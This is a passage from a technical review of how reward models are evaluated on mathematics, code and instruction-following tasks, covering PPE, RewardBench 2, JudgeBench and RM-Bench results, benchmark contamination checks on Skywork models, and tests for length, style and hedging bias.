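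Measured recall falls in the same way. At the lower base rate, a true recall of 0.80 would be measured as 0.61, while the false-positive rate would stay close to 0.20 and precision would rise only from 0.31 to 0.33. A team working on hard problems could therefore reject a decent reward model because of errors in the team's labels.

Labelling mistakes that are related to the scores can make the reward model look better or worse than it is. If a checker rejects correct answers in an unusual format and the reward model also scores that format low, the reward model will look better. If it scores those answers high, it will look worse, because the checker's errors will be counted as false positives. A team can find such cases by reading the highest-scoring responses labelled incorrect and the lowest-scoring responses labelled correct. Those responses can't be used to estimate $a$ and $b$, since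 they were picked for disagreement. Estimating $a$ and $b$ requires checking a random sample from each label by hand.

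## Results on labelled mathematics, code and instruction-following responses

The most detailed published results for ArmoRM, InternLM2-Reward and the first Skywork models on checkable tasks come from PPE, the 2024 dataset described in the previous section. These models ranked a correct mathematics answer above an incorrect one about 70 per cent of the time. On code, most did little better than chance. Newer reward models score much higher, but their developers often publish averages that hide differences between domains.

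### The PPE correctness test

The five benchmarks in PPE's correctness test are MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short Python programs) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check). Frick and colleagues generated the responses with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. After removing prompts that were too easy or too hard, they selected up to 128 prompts per model from each benchmark. This gave them 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, or 81,760 responses in total.

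Frick and colleagues changed the benchmarks' own prompts to get more varied responses. For MATH, they asked for step-by-step reasoning and used a symbolic solver to compare answers, so that 1¾ and 7/4 count as the same answer. For IFEval, they told the models that following every instruction was extremely important. MBPP-Plus needed more work because some models wrote almost the same program every time. They asked for comments explaining each part of the code, which made the programs longer and more varied. They also put the basic tests into the prompt as examples and graded the programs on the remaining, more extensive tests.

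Pairwise accuracy uses five pairs drawn per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect response from the same model. The AUC uses all 32 responses, with scores rescaled within each prompt. The table shows both measures for the reward models covered here and, below them, three others for comparison.

| Reward model | MATH accuracy | MATH AUC | MBPP-Plus accuracy | MBPP-Plus AUC | IFEval accuracy | IFEval AUC |
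|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 0.71 | 0.659 | 0.54 | 0.538 | 0.58 | 0.573 |
| InternLM2-Reward 7B | 0.73 | 0.718 | 0.44 | 0.464 | 0.64 | 0.605 |
| InternLM2-Reward 20B | 0.70 | 0.691 | 0.58 | 0.574 | 0.62 | 0.595 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 0.70 | 0.678 | 0.52 | 0.523 | 0.61 | 0.586 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | 0.63 | 0.582 | 0.59 | 0.572 | 0.54 | 0.536 |
| Athene-RM 70B | 0.79 | 0.760 | 0.68 | 0.661 | 0.62 | 0.594 |
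| OffsetBias 8B | 0.68 | 0.617 | 0.74 | 0.710 | 0.62 | 0.594 |
| Length baseline | 0.50 | 0.528 | 0.31 | 0.330 | 0.52 | 0.511 |

Each accuracy figure is based on about 2,560 pairs from only 512 prompts. If outcomes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the formula from the previous section gives an effective sample size of about 850 pairs, and the 95 per cent interval is roughly ±0.03. ArmoRM, InternLM2 20B and Skywork 8B are therefore practically tied on MATH. The 27B Skywork model's scores on MATH and IFEval are too far below the others to be noise.

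Model size was a poor guide to accuracy. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, with 340 billion parameters, scored 0.65 on MATH, 0.49 on MBPP-Plus and 0.63 on IFEval. InternLM2's 7B model beat it on mathematics and matched it on instruction following. No model in the comparison exceeded 0.64 on IFEval. A team that needed a reward for checkable instructions would have gained little from any of these models and could have run the checker instead.

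### Why the code scores were so low

InternLM2's 7B model scored 0.44 on code, so it ranked the incorrect program above the correct one more often than the reverse. A policy trained on those rankings would learn to write worse programs. ArmoRM and the 8B Skywork model scored only slightly above 0.5.

Length probably accounts for part of the problem. Frick and colleagues' length baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, gives longer responses higher scores, and its accuracy on MBPP-Plus was 0.31. The incorrect program was usually the longer one in this dataset, so always choosing the shorter program would have scored about 0.69. That is higher than every reward model in the comparison except OffsetBias, which its developers trained on data meant to counter judges' biases. Human raters often prefer longer answers, so a reward model trained on their preferences may also give longer programs higher scores,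 which would lower its accuracy on code like this.

General-purpose language models acting as judges had trouble with the same pairs. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o mini both scored 0.54 on MBPP-Plus with one judging prompt and 0.52 with another. The prompt mattered far more on MATH, where Claude 3.5 scored 0.86 with the prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark and 0.63 with the one from AlpacaEval. A generative judge's published accuracy therefore applies only to the prompt used to measure it.

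### Best-of-N on the same responses

Frick and colleagues also simulated best-of-N for every N from 1 to 32. Their figures by benchmark appear to be the highest accuracy each reward model reached at any N, since they are generally above the results at N = 32. The last column of the table below instead gives the best-of-32 accuracy, averaged over the four response generators and all five benchmarks.

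| Reward model | Peak on MATH | Peak on MBPP-Plus | Peak on IFEval | Average at N = 32, all five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 0.508 | 0.602 | 0.601 | 0.566 |
| InternLM2-Reward 7B | 0.552 | 0.562 | 0.658 | 0.553 |
| InternLM2-Reward 20B | 0.538 | 0.654 | 0.652 | 0.593 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 0.500 | 0.581 | 0.639 | 0.557 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | 0.462 | 0.691 | 0.583 | 0.529 |
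| Length baseline | 0.349 | 0.568 | 0.539 | 0.390 |

On code, the length baseline did worse as N grew, so its peak of 0.568 must be close to the accuracy of a single random response. InternLM2's 7B model peaked at 0.562, which means that choosing programs by its score did not improve accuracy. On MATH, choosing responses by the same model's score raised accuracy from about a third, the accuracy of a random response, to 0.552.

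All the reward models ended below their peak. InternLM2 7B had the largest drop among the models covered here. On responses from Claude 3 Haiku, accuracy averaged over the five benchmarks peaked at 0.565 and fell to 0.462 at N = 32. A team that had tested it only at N = 4 or 8 could have missed the drop.

A reward model's AUC can be only loosely related to its best-of-N performance. On code, the 27B Skywork model had an AUC of 0.572, about the same as InternLM2 20B's, but its best-of-N peak was 0.691, compared with 0.654 for InternLM2 20B. The Skywork model's ranking was apparently better at the top than in the middle.

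### Skywork-Reward-V2 on the same test

All of those results are for models from 2024. In 2025, Liu and colleagues ran PPE's correctness test on their V2 models and several older ones. Their main comparison gives each model's average over the five PPE benchmarks and also includes the original RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE correctness |
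|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 90.4 | 66.5 | 60.6 |
| InternLM2-Reward 20B | 90.2 | 56.3 | 63.0 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B v0.2 | 93.1 | 71.8 | 62.5 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 61.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 68.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 75.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 83.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B, experimental version | 97.8 | 86.5 | 87.2 |

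The averages for ArmoRM and InternLM2 20B agree with those of Frick and colleagues (0.61 and 0.63), which suggests that the two teams ran the test the same way. The smallest V2 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored more than six points higher than the previous generation's 27B model. The Llama 8B version also scored higher than GPT-4o (67.1) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (69.2) used as judges.

An average over five benchmarks could hide a weak domain. A model that scores 57 on code and 90 on each of the other four benchmarks would still average 83.4. Liu and colleagues' best-of-N results are somewhat reassuring, because accuracy kept rising with N for every V2 model on every PPE benchmark, except for the 1.7B model on GPQA. The V2 models must therefore rank programs better than chance, unlike InternLM2 7B. However, the PPE prompts come from benchmarks that had been public for some time when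 Skywork collected its 40 million pairs, so part of the gain could reflect memorised items, as the next section discusses.

### RewardBench 2 by domain

RewardBench 2 reduces that risk by using new prompts. About 70 per cent of its 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. Malik and colleagues also checked that none of the prompts overlapped with twenty widely used benchmarks. The set has six domains: factuality (475 prompts), precise instruction following (160), mathematics (183), safety (450), focus (495) and ties (102). In every domain except ties, the reward model has to score the one good response above three bad ones.

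The mathematics questions range from middle-school geometry to college calculus and include some physics and chemistry. Malik and colleagues sampled five responses from each of several models that are strong at mathematics. They used Llama 3.1 8B to compare the responses with the majority answer before the hand check described earlier. One question asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct response is that it is acute and scalene. The incorrect responses say it is obtuse, and one gives the reason that 80° is greater than 90°. These errors occurred naturally, each in a solution that otherwise looks competent.

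To test precise instruction following, Malik and colleagues added constraints to ordinary questions, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. All four responses to a prompt come from the same model. If they came from different models, one response could be well written but break the constraint while another met it clumsily, and it would be unclear which should score higher. They also removed constraints that made responses much worse, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

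The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the best response scored highest. It includes the focus domain, whose bad responses answer a slightly different question, for comparison.

| Model | Mathematics | Precise instruction following | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B | 77.6 | 66.3 | 98.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 8B | 77.0 | 50.0 | 96.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 3B | 69.4 | 45.6 | 96.0 |
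| Skywork-Reward 27B | 70.5 | 40.3 | 93.2 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B v0.2 | 67.2 | 37.5 | 91.7 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 62.8 | 42.5 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | 89.8 | 61.9 | 80.5 |

Random scoring would give 25 per cent, so these figures can't be compared directly with pairwise accuracy. They can be roughly converted if the scores of good and bad responses both follow normal distributions with the same spread. A model with a pairwise accuracy of 70 per cent would then rank the best of four responses first about 47 per cent of the time, and one with 86 per cent about 70 per cent of the time. On this assumption, the 8B Skywork model's 62.8 on mathematics corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 81 per cent, well above its 70 per cent on PPE's MATH pairs. Its 42.5 on instruction following corresponds to about 66 per cent, not far from its 61 per cent on IFEval. The V2 Llama 8B model's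 scores correspond to about 90 per cent on mathematics and 83 per cent on instruction following.

The mathematics and instruction-following domains contain few prompts, so small differences between models mean little. The 95 per cent interval for the V2 Llama 8B model is about ±6 points on mathematics and ±7 on instruction following. The 2.8-point gap between the two versions of the 27B model on instruction following amounts to four or five prompts. The 16-point gap between the V2 models based on Llama 8B and Qwen3 8B is too large to be chance, although Skywork trained both on the same 26 million pairs.

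The base model also affects the mathematics score. When Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models on the same combined preference data, one built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 71.6, compared with 61.7 for one built on Llama 3.1 8B and 69.9 for one built on Llama 3.1 70B. Liu and colleagues measured 71.6 for the V2 model based on Qwen3 0.6B and 59.6 for the one based on Llama 3.2 1B. A Qwen base looks like a good start for a small mathematics reward model, though the advantage had disappeared among the 8B models of the V2 series.

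Malik and colleagues' table of the top models does not include ArmoRM or InternLM2. Liu and colleagues report overall scores of 66.5 for ArmoRM and 56.3 for InternLM2 20B, but these are averages over all six domains and can't be used to estimate scores on mathematics or instruction following. For example, the 8B Skywork model's overall score of 73.1 is well above its mathematics score because it scores above 93 on safety and focus.

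RewardBench 2 has no code domain. A few of its constraints apply to code, such as writing all variable names in a particular style, but they test formatting, not whether the program works. Malik and colleagues found that mathematics scores predicted best-of-N results on a coding benchmark, but a team with code in its training mix still needs to test the reward model on code directly.

### JudgeBench on mathematics and code

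JudgeBench, which Liu and colleagues also used, takes its pairs from difficult evaluation sets, including LiveCodeBench for programming. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. Liu and colleagues compared their V2 models with general-purpose language models used as judges, some of which reason at length before giving a verdict.

| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B | 89.3 | 78.6 |
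| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 8B | 82.1 | 73.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 3B | 87.5 | 59.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 82.1 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4o | 75.0 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.4 | 92.9 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 87.5 | 100 |

As in PPE, code was harder than mathematics for the scalar reward models. The 3B model matched o3-mini on mathematics but scored 40 points below it on code. The reasoning models did better on code than on mathematics, perhaps because they can trace a program step by step before they answer, while a scalar reward model processes the text in a single pass.

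These percentages are uncertain. The code scores are all multiples of 1/42 and almost all the mathematics scores are multiples of 1/56, which implies 42 code pairs and 56 mathematics pairs. With 42 pairs, the interval for the V2 Llama 8B model's code score is about ±12 points. The 40-point gap is convincing, but the ranking of the V2 models is less so.

Malik and colleagues also list RewardMATH, a 2024 mathematics benchmark that compares more than two responses per problem. Like PPE, it reuses existing prompts.

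### Why one model scores 95 on one benchmark and 60 on another

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the open reward model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 95.1 on RewardBench but 64.4 on PPE's correctness test. ArmoRM and the older Skywork models also scored about 30 points lower on PPE's test than on RewardBench. In both benchmarks the model compares two responses, so the number of responses can't explain these gaps.

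A better explanation is how the errors were produced. Frick and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks often created the bad response by altering the good one or by changing the prompt to force a mistake. RewardBench's code examples, for instance, pair a correct implementation with a buggy one, and its other sources include adversarial examples. PPE contains only mistakes that models made on their own, in responses that can closely resemble the correct ones.

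Malik and colleagues tested this explanation while building the factuality domain of RewardBench 2. They collected ordinary wrong answers and wrong answers from models told to insert subtle errors. Reward models scored lowest on the set with only ordinary errors. The full benchmark shows a similar pattern. The 8B Skywork model scored 96.2 on focus, where the bad responses come from a deliberately altered question, and 42.5 on precise instruction following, where they are a model's own failures. Both domains use four responses, so the number of responses can't explain the gap of more than 50 points. But the tasks also differ, since noticing an off-topic answer is easier than counting words or checking every sentence for an emoji.

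Models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, and the number of responses they choose from affects this gap. By the rough conversion above, going from two responses to four would lower a score of 86 to 70 even if the pairs were no harder.

The model that wrote the responses also affects the result. Frick and colleagues report the AUC separately for each of their four generators, averaged over the five benchmarks:

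| Reward model | Gemma-2-9B | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3-8B | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 0.655 | 0.577 | 0.616 | 0.591 |
| InternLM2-Reward 7B | 0.657 | 0.573 | 0.655 | 0.569 |
| InternLM2-Reward 20B | 0.629 | 0.603 | 0.650 | 0.603 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 0.639 | 0.594 | 0.619 | 0.578 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | 0.553 | 0.519 | 0.562 | 0.550 |

All 14 reward models in the full comparison had a lower AUC on GPT-4o mini's responses than on Gemma's. This fits Frick and colleagues' expectation that a stronger generator makes subtler mistakes. But several reward models found Claude 3 Haiku's responses about as difficult as GPT-4o mini's, so strength is not the only factor. The ranking of the reward models also changes with the generator. InternLM2 7B is the best of these five on Gemma's responses but fourth on GPT-4o mini's and Claude 3 Haiku's. A team that chose it for its results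 on Gemma could get worse results with another policy.

Malik and colleagues scored responses from eight models to 977 prompts and found that reward models ranked the outputs of their own base model, or of its relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. On a benchmark that mixes responses from different models, a Llama-based reward model could therefore gain or lose points depending on whether the Llama response was the good one. PPE avoids this effect by comparing only responses from the same model.

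### What ranking scores imply about precision and recall

Most reward-model benchmarks do not report precision and recall. Malik and colleagues' overview of eight benchmarks lists only two kinds of metric, accuracy on responses with known labels and agreement with human or language-model judges. PPE adds AUC and best-of-N but does not set a score threshold. A team that plans to accept or reject individual responses therefore can't get its error rates from these results.

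It can estimate them. If the scores of correct and incorrect responses follow normal distributions with the same spread, a reward model with a given AUC and recall $R$ has a false-positive rate of

$$F = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(R) - \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 8B Skywork model's AUC on MATH was 0.678. To accept 80 per cent of the correct answers, it would also have to accept about 57 per cent of the incorrect ones. At the same recall, the rate would be about 70 per cent on IFEval and 78 per cent on MBPP-Plus. If only a tenth of the policy's answers to MATH problems were correct, about 13 per cent of the accepted answers would be.

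The V2 Llama 8B model's average pairwise accuracy of 83.4 per cent on PPE would imply a false-positive rate of about 30 per cent at the same recall. If a tenth of the responses were correct, precision would be about 23 per cent. So even a leading scalar model from 2025 would be a poor filter on hard problems, at least under this assumption. PPE also calculates AUC from rescaled scores, so a threshold on raw scores could do better or worse. These estimates can help a team decide which models to test on its own responses.

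### Measured precision and recall on code

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports precision and recall for language models that judge programs. Its benchmark, USACO-JUDGE, has 900 C++ programs for 39 problems from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad, and 630 of the programs are for the harder Gold and Platinum problems. Five language models and five human competitors wrote the programs. A third of the programs pass all the official tests, and the rest range from near misses to programs that fail most tests. The judge sees only the problem and the program, not the official tests.

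The table shows results on the harder problems for three general-purpose models and Arbiter, a 35B model that Deng and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning to write and run its own tests. The general-purpose models judged each program without running it. The last two columns are approximate values calculated from the reported precision and recall using Bayes' rule.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied false-positive rate | Precision if a tenth are correct |
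|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91% | 80% | 4% | 70% |
| Arbiter | 83% | 67% | 7% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview | 74% | 76% | 14% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50% | 50% | 25% | 18% |

GPT-5.5's judgments would be a useful training signal at the benchmark's base rate, but if a policy solved a tenth of its problems, three in ten of the programs GPT-5.5 accepted would be wrong. GPT-OSS-120B's precision is 50 per cent, only moderately better than the 33 per cent from accepting every program.

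Running code helps a great deal in judging responses. Arbiter's base model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had a precision of 48 per cent and a recall of 25 per cent when it judged from the text alone. With a sandbox, its precision rose to 59 per cent and its recall to 61 per cent before any further training. A scalar reward model can't use a sandbox, which may help to explain why most of the scalar models did worse on code than on mathematics in PPE and JudgeBench.

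Deng and colleagues also tried to make Arbiter more cautious by penalising it for accepting faulty programs. In a comparison of two training runs, the penalty raised precision on the harder problems from 77.8 to 81.0 per cent but lowered recall from 76.7 to 62.9 per cent. The implied false-positive rate fell by less than recall did, from about 11 to 7 per cent, so J (recall minus the false-positive rate) dropped from about 0.66 to 0.56. By that measure, the more precise judge would have provided a weaker training signal. Deng and colleagues trained the final model without the penalty.

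The official tests used as labels also miss some faulty programs. Arbiter found a program with full marks that gave a wrong answer to a three-line input because it treated zero as "no constraint", although zero was also a legal value. Another contained a loop that would run 40 billion times on a valid input. Deng and colleagues counted an officially accepted program as faulty when a judge produced a valid input that broke it. A team that relies on ordinary unit tests will have more of these errors in its labels and will probably find fewer of them.

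In a separate experiment, Deng and colleagues used Arbiter to choose among programs sampled from two Qwen3 models, which is closer to a team's own situation. Arbiter accepted 88.8 per cent of the 30B model's correct programs and 3.6 per cent of its incorrect ones. For the 235B model, it accepted almost the same share of correct programs, 88.3 per cent, but its false-positive rate rose to 6.3 per cent. This is consistent with the PPE results by generator, where a stronger model's responses were harder to judge. A false-positive rate measured at the start of training may therefore be too low once the policy has improved.

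## Tests for memorised benchmarks and for reliance on style

A reward model can do well on a public benchmark because its training data contained the test items or close copies of them (contamination). It can also do well because the benchmark's correct responses happen to be longer or better formatted than the incorrect ones. A tester can check for both problems by changing something that should not affect which response is better, such as the wording of an instruction or the length of a correct answer, and scoring the items again. If the ranking changes, it depended at least partly on the altered feature.

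### The overlap between Skywork's first training set and RewardBench

The best-documented overlap is between RewardBench and some of the preference pairs that Skywork published in September 2024, when Skywork's models led that benchmark. Zhilin Wang (2025) recounts in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that RewardBench co-author Nathan Lambert found the overlap and traced it to a Magpie dataset. Magpie's developers obtain prompts by giving a chat model an empty user turn and recording the question it writes. Lambert thought it likely that Meta had trained Llama on some of the RewardBench prompts and that Llama then reproduced them.

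For version 0.2, Skywork removed the 4,957 pairs, about 6 per cent of the set, that shared a run of more than seven words with a RewardBench item. Liu and colleagues report that the retrained models scored slightly higher on RewardBench, rising from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8B model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the 27B model. The overlap had therefore not visibly inflated the scores, perhaps because the prompts matched but the responses did not. On RM-Bench, described below, the 8B model fell from 71.8 to 64.7.

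Data flaws can also spread from one reward model to another. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the developers of INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B trained it on the version 0.2 pairs with added ratings of how much better each chosen response was. Skywork used the same pairs to start its V2 collection. Lambert could find the original overlap only because Skywork had published the data, but Skywork has not published the V2 data.

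### Removing an irrelevant instruction from JudgeBench

Wang doubted the Skywork-Reward-V2 results when they appeared in July 2025. The experimental Llama 8B model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, ranked first on all seven benchmarks, even though scores on them often correlate poorly with each other. Its JudgeBench score was close to that of o3-mini, even though o3-mini reasons at length before answering and the Skywork model reads each response once.

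Wang looked for a feature of JudgeBench that a model might have learned without getting better at judging. The knowledge category has 154 pairs of responses to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Each prompt ends with an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times, so a response that chooses K ends with KKKKK. MMLU-Pro's own prompts have no such instruction. Wang deleted the instruction from JudgeBench's prompts and the repeated letters from the responses, which still stated their answers elsewhere. He then rescored the pairs with five Skywork models. The last column below converts his percentages into pairs.

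| Skywork model | Original accuracy | After removal | Drop in points | Net pairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 Llama 8B, experimental version | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 | 21 |
| V2 Llama 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 | 7 |
| V2 Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 | 9 |
| Llama 8B, first release | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 | 8 or 9 |
| Llama 8B v0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 | 9 |

Wang's original scores for the three V2 models differ from those in Skywork's paper by at most three pairs, so a mistake in his set-up is unlikely to explain the drop.

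Sampling error is a bigger concern. A score of 80.5 per cent on 154 pairs has a 95 per cent interval of about ±6 points. But each model judged the same pairs twice, so the uncertainty of the drop depends on how many verdicts changed. If $b$ of $n$ pairs go from right to wrong and $c$ go from wrong to right, the drop and its approximate interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

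Wang gives only the totals, so the uncertainty in the experimental model's 13.6-point drop depends on how many verdicts we assume improved. It is ± 5.4 points if none did and ± 7.9 if ten did. Chance is a poor explanation for the drop in either case.

The comparison with the other models is less certain. The experimental model lost 9 points more than the standard V2 Llama 8B model. Under the same two assumptions, and if the models' changes are independent, the interval around that difference is between ±6 and ±10 points. Wang also notes that the experimental model ended up behind the standard one, but it was only five pairs behind, which is too small a gap to mean much.

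### What the drop can and cannot show

The experimental model relied on the removed text, probably more than the other models did. It was trained on the same data as the standard V2 Llama 8B model, plus pairs with reversed labels, so any real difference between the two probably comes from those pairs.

The test can't show what was in the models' training data, which may have included JudgeBench items or other questions with the same instruction. The scores could also have fallen without contamination, because a scalar reward model computes its score from its internal state at the last token. When a response ends in KKKKK, that token is part of the answer. If the letters are removed, the model has to rely on the answer given earlier in the response. This could explain why all five models lost about 5 points or more.

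To help separate these explanations, the tester could also replace the repeated letters with another clear ending, such as "Final answer: K", and change the instruction to match. If accuracy recovers, the model needed a clearly marked answer; otherwise, it probably depended on JudgeBench's particular wording.

Wang calls the design imperfect and says the result is possible but not definitive evidence of contamination. He has a competing interest because he develops reward models at NVIDIA. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) claimed first place on the JudgeBench leaderboard that September with 81.4 per cent, slightly below the 82 per cent Wang had measured for Skywork's experimental model.

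### Skywork's checks and the base model

Skywork does not appear to have answered Wang directly. In July 2025 a reader asked Liu and colleagues on Hugging Face whether they would release the preference data, and the thread shows no answer. A later revision of the paper comes closest to a reply. It describes how the team searched its data for test items and adds reinforcement learning runs, which Wang had criticised the paper for lacking.

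Liu and colleagues removed every pair whose prompt shared a run of 13 words with the first prompt of any item in the benchmarks they used. JudgeBench's repeated-letter instruction begins with a 15-word sentence, so the filter, if it worked as described, would have removed any training prompt that contained that sentence verbatim. They then searched prompts and responses together for shared runs of 5 to 13 words, using a language model to set aside common phrases, and found no further contamination.

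These checks make verbatim copies less likely but do not rule out paraphrases. Wang points out that this kind of search can miss a multiple-choice question if someone shuffles the options or writes "a." instead of "A)". Outsiders can't repeat the search without the data.

RewardBench 2 provides some independent evidence in Skywork's favour. It appeared in June 2025, a month before the V2 models, and most of its prompts were new. The experimental model scored 2.4 points higher than the standard one on RewardBench 2, compared with 3.4 points higher on JudgeBench and 3.2 on RM-Bench. If this advantage came only from memorising older benchmarks, it should have been much smaller on RewardBench 2.

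Contamination can also come from the language model a reward model is built on. Wang suspected this because the Llama models outperformed the Qwen3 8B model, by figures he gives as 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench. Those figures match the experimental Llama model, which had extra training data. For the two models trained on the same pairs, the gaps are 10.2 and 6.6 points. These are still large, but a base model better suited to the task would also produce them.

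More recent work makes the concern more plausible in general. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested base models on 20 benchmarks and found that some could reproduce complete questions and reference answers that were not in their input. A team can check its reward model's base model for this with the method in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which is to give the model the first 60 per cent of each problem and count how often it reproduces the rest exactly or states the correct answer. If the reward model's text-generating layer has been replaced, the team can't run this test on the reward model itself.

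### Correct and incorrect answers in different styles

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can recognise the better answer when the worse one has a more attractive style. Its prompts cover chat, mathematics, code and safety, and many of its incorrect responses differ from the correct ones by only a few words. The correct response has the more attractive style in easy pairs, the same style as the incorrect one in normal pairs, and the less attractive style in hard pairs.

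Liu and colleagues report all three accuracies, which can be roughly converted into $c$, the score advantage a response gets from being correct, and $s$, the advantage it gets from its style. If score differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, accuracy is $\Phi(c+s)$ on easy pairs and $\Phi(c-s)$ on hard ones, where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The last two columns are calculated this way.

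| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correctness $c$ | Style $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| InternLM2-Reward 20B | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B v0.2 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 | – | – |
| Skywork-Reward 27B v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
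| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B, experimental version | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

Style counted for more than correctness with the 27B Skywork model, which chose the incorrect response more often than the correct one on hard pairs. InternLM2 20B depended least on style among the 2024 models in the table. ArmoRM depended on it somewhat more, despite its built-in correction for verbosity. The conversion doesn't work for the 8B v0.2 model, which did worse on easy pairs than on normal ones, so its reaction to style must be more complicated than a preference for the richer version.

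The two V2 Llama 8B models have the smallest gaps between easy and hard pairs, mostly because they are better at recognising correct answers. By this estimate, the standard version weights style about as heavily as ArmoRM does, but correctness three times as heavily. But RM-Bench was already public in 2024, so the doubts about memorised items also apply to these results.

reWordBench, from 2025, uses rewriting more generally. Its developers applied predefined transformations to RewardBench items, such as paraphrases, that preserve the meaning or at least the correct ranking. Comparing accuracy before and after a transformation shows how much of a RewardBench score depends on exact wording. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), points to the weakness of a fixed set of transformed items: once published, they can enter training data like any other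 benchmark. A team should therefore produce fresh rewrites instead of reusing published ones.

### Length, padding and hedging

The simplest check for length bias is to score a baseline that always prefers the longer response, which requires no rewriting. On PPE, this baseline scored 31 per cent on code, while Frick and colleagues report 48 to 52 per cent for the other four domains. Length was thus strongly misleading in code and almost uninformative elsewhere. A team should compute the same baseline on its own labelled pairs.

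It should then compute the reward model's accuracy separately for pairs in which the correct response is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. Suppose a reward model is right on 80 per cent of pairs when the correct response is longer and 28 per cent when it is shorter. On data like MBPP-Plus, where the correct response is longer in only 31 per cent of pairs, its overall accuracy would be 44 per cent, the same as InternLM2's 7B model. If the two kinds of pair were equally common, it would score 54 per cent and seem weak rather than biased towards longer responses.

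Length may be related to other differences between responses, so an experiment that changes only length gives stronger evidence. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *One Bias After Another*, using grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times, then took one correct and one incorrect answer, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then expanded the correct answer to an average of 477 words. A reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether it sees the original or the expanded version.

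Fein and colleagues padded correct answers to test whether five reward models could judge correctness regardless of length, and none could. An older model based on DeBERTa was no better than chance on the original answers but usually preferred the correct answer once it was padded, because it was longer. Several newer models, including three Skywork V2 models, had the opposite bias and ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one less often after padding. Fein and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they filtered their data against long responses. Padding is arguably a real defect, but a reward model meant to measure correctness should not prefer a short wrong answer to a long right one.

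This test and RM-Bench change different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict, even though the V2 models do better on RM-Bench when the correct response has the richer style. A response can be longer because it has more detail and formatting, or because someone has padded it. A reward model may score a response higher for the first and lower for the second, so a team should test them separately.

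Fein and colleagues also added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. Hedging the correct answer this way reduced accuracy by 22.6 per cent on average, and every reward model scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. They also found biases towards certain answer positions and towards or against the styles of particular language models.

Some of these biases can be reduced without retraining. For length, Fein and colleagues averaged the reward model's final internal states for padded answers and for concise ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction $p$ of length 1. They then removed that direction from the state $h$ of every new response before the last layer computed its score:

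$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

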